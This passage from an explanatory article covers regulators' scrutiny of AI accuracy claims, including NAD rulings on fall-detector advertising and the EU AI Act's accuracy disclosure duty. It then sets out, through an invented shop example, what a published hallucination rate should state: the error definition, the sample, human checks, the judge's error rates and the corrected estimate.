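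The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's own watchdog, has also examined AI claims. SafelyYou, which sells a system that detects falls in care homes, submitted data on more than 143,000 falls. According to Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, NAD still rejected the claim that the system was "proven to reduce falls", because the company had said in its own report that the data could not establish a cause. NAD did accept a claim about reductions in falls and emergency visits that SafelyYou had limited to "the senior living communities we serve".

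Another company, Kami Vision, had advertised "99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts" for its fall detector. *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims* (2026) reports that the company stopped making the claim after NAD opened an inquiry, so NAD never ruled on it. A detector that is 99 percent accurate can still give false alerts. If it assesses 1,000 movements, one of which is a fall, it makes ten mistakes, and at least nine of them are false alerts.

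Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. It sets no general maximum error rate. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the duty wouldn't normally apply to a kitchenware shop's assistant. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system.

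### What a published rate needs to state

The Texas settlement calls for a definition and a method, and most of the problems in measuring hallucinations arise in one or the other. The table continues the invented example and shows what the shop would need to publish for a reader to interpret its rate or repeat the measurement.

| Item | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| System and period | Support assistant, version 7, all of November |
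| Definition of an error | At least one false claim, however minor; true claims that no policy page mentions are not errors |
| Answers in the total | 100,000 delivered answers with at least one claim; refusals left out and reported separately, at 6 percent of replies |
| Conversations left out | Those with attachments, about 9 percent |
| Sample | 500 answers, drawn at random |
| Human checks | Staff with access to order records and the rules in force that day, who did not see the judge's verdicts; no answers left undecided |
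| Reliability of the labels | Two people independently checked 100 of the answers and agreed on 93 |
| Automatic judge | Model, version and prompt; raw rate 12.0 percent, sensitivity 73.1 percent, specificity 94.6 percent |
| Correction | Prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight, using November's audit |
| Result | 10.2 percent of answers, with a 95 percent interval from 8.1 to 12.3 percent |
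| Other uses of the judge and ratings | Neither used to train the assistant or filter its answers |
| Changes since the last figure | New returns policy on November 10; same judge; October's rate recalculated by the same method |

An operator that publishes a grounding score instead of a hallucination rate should describe it as the share of claims that the source documents support, and name those documents. If it publishes only a judge's raw rate, it should label the rate as uncorrected. Even a large company can disclose the judge's prompt, as OpenAI did for its tests of GPT-5 on public question sets.

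The table won't fit into an advertisement, but a short claim can still be accurate: "In November, we checked 500 of our assistant's answers by hand and estimate that about one in ten contained a mistake." The shop can link to the rest directly below the claim.
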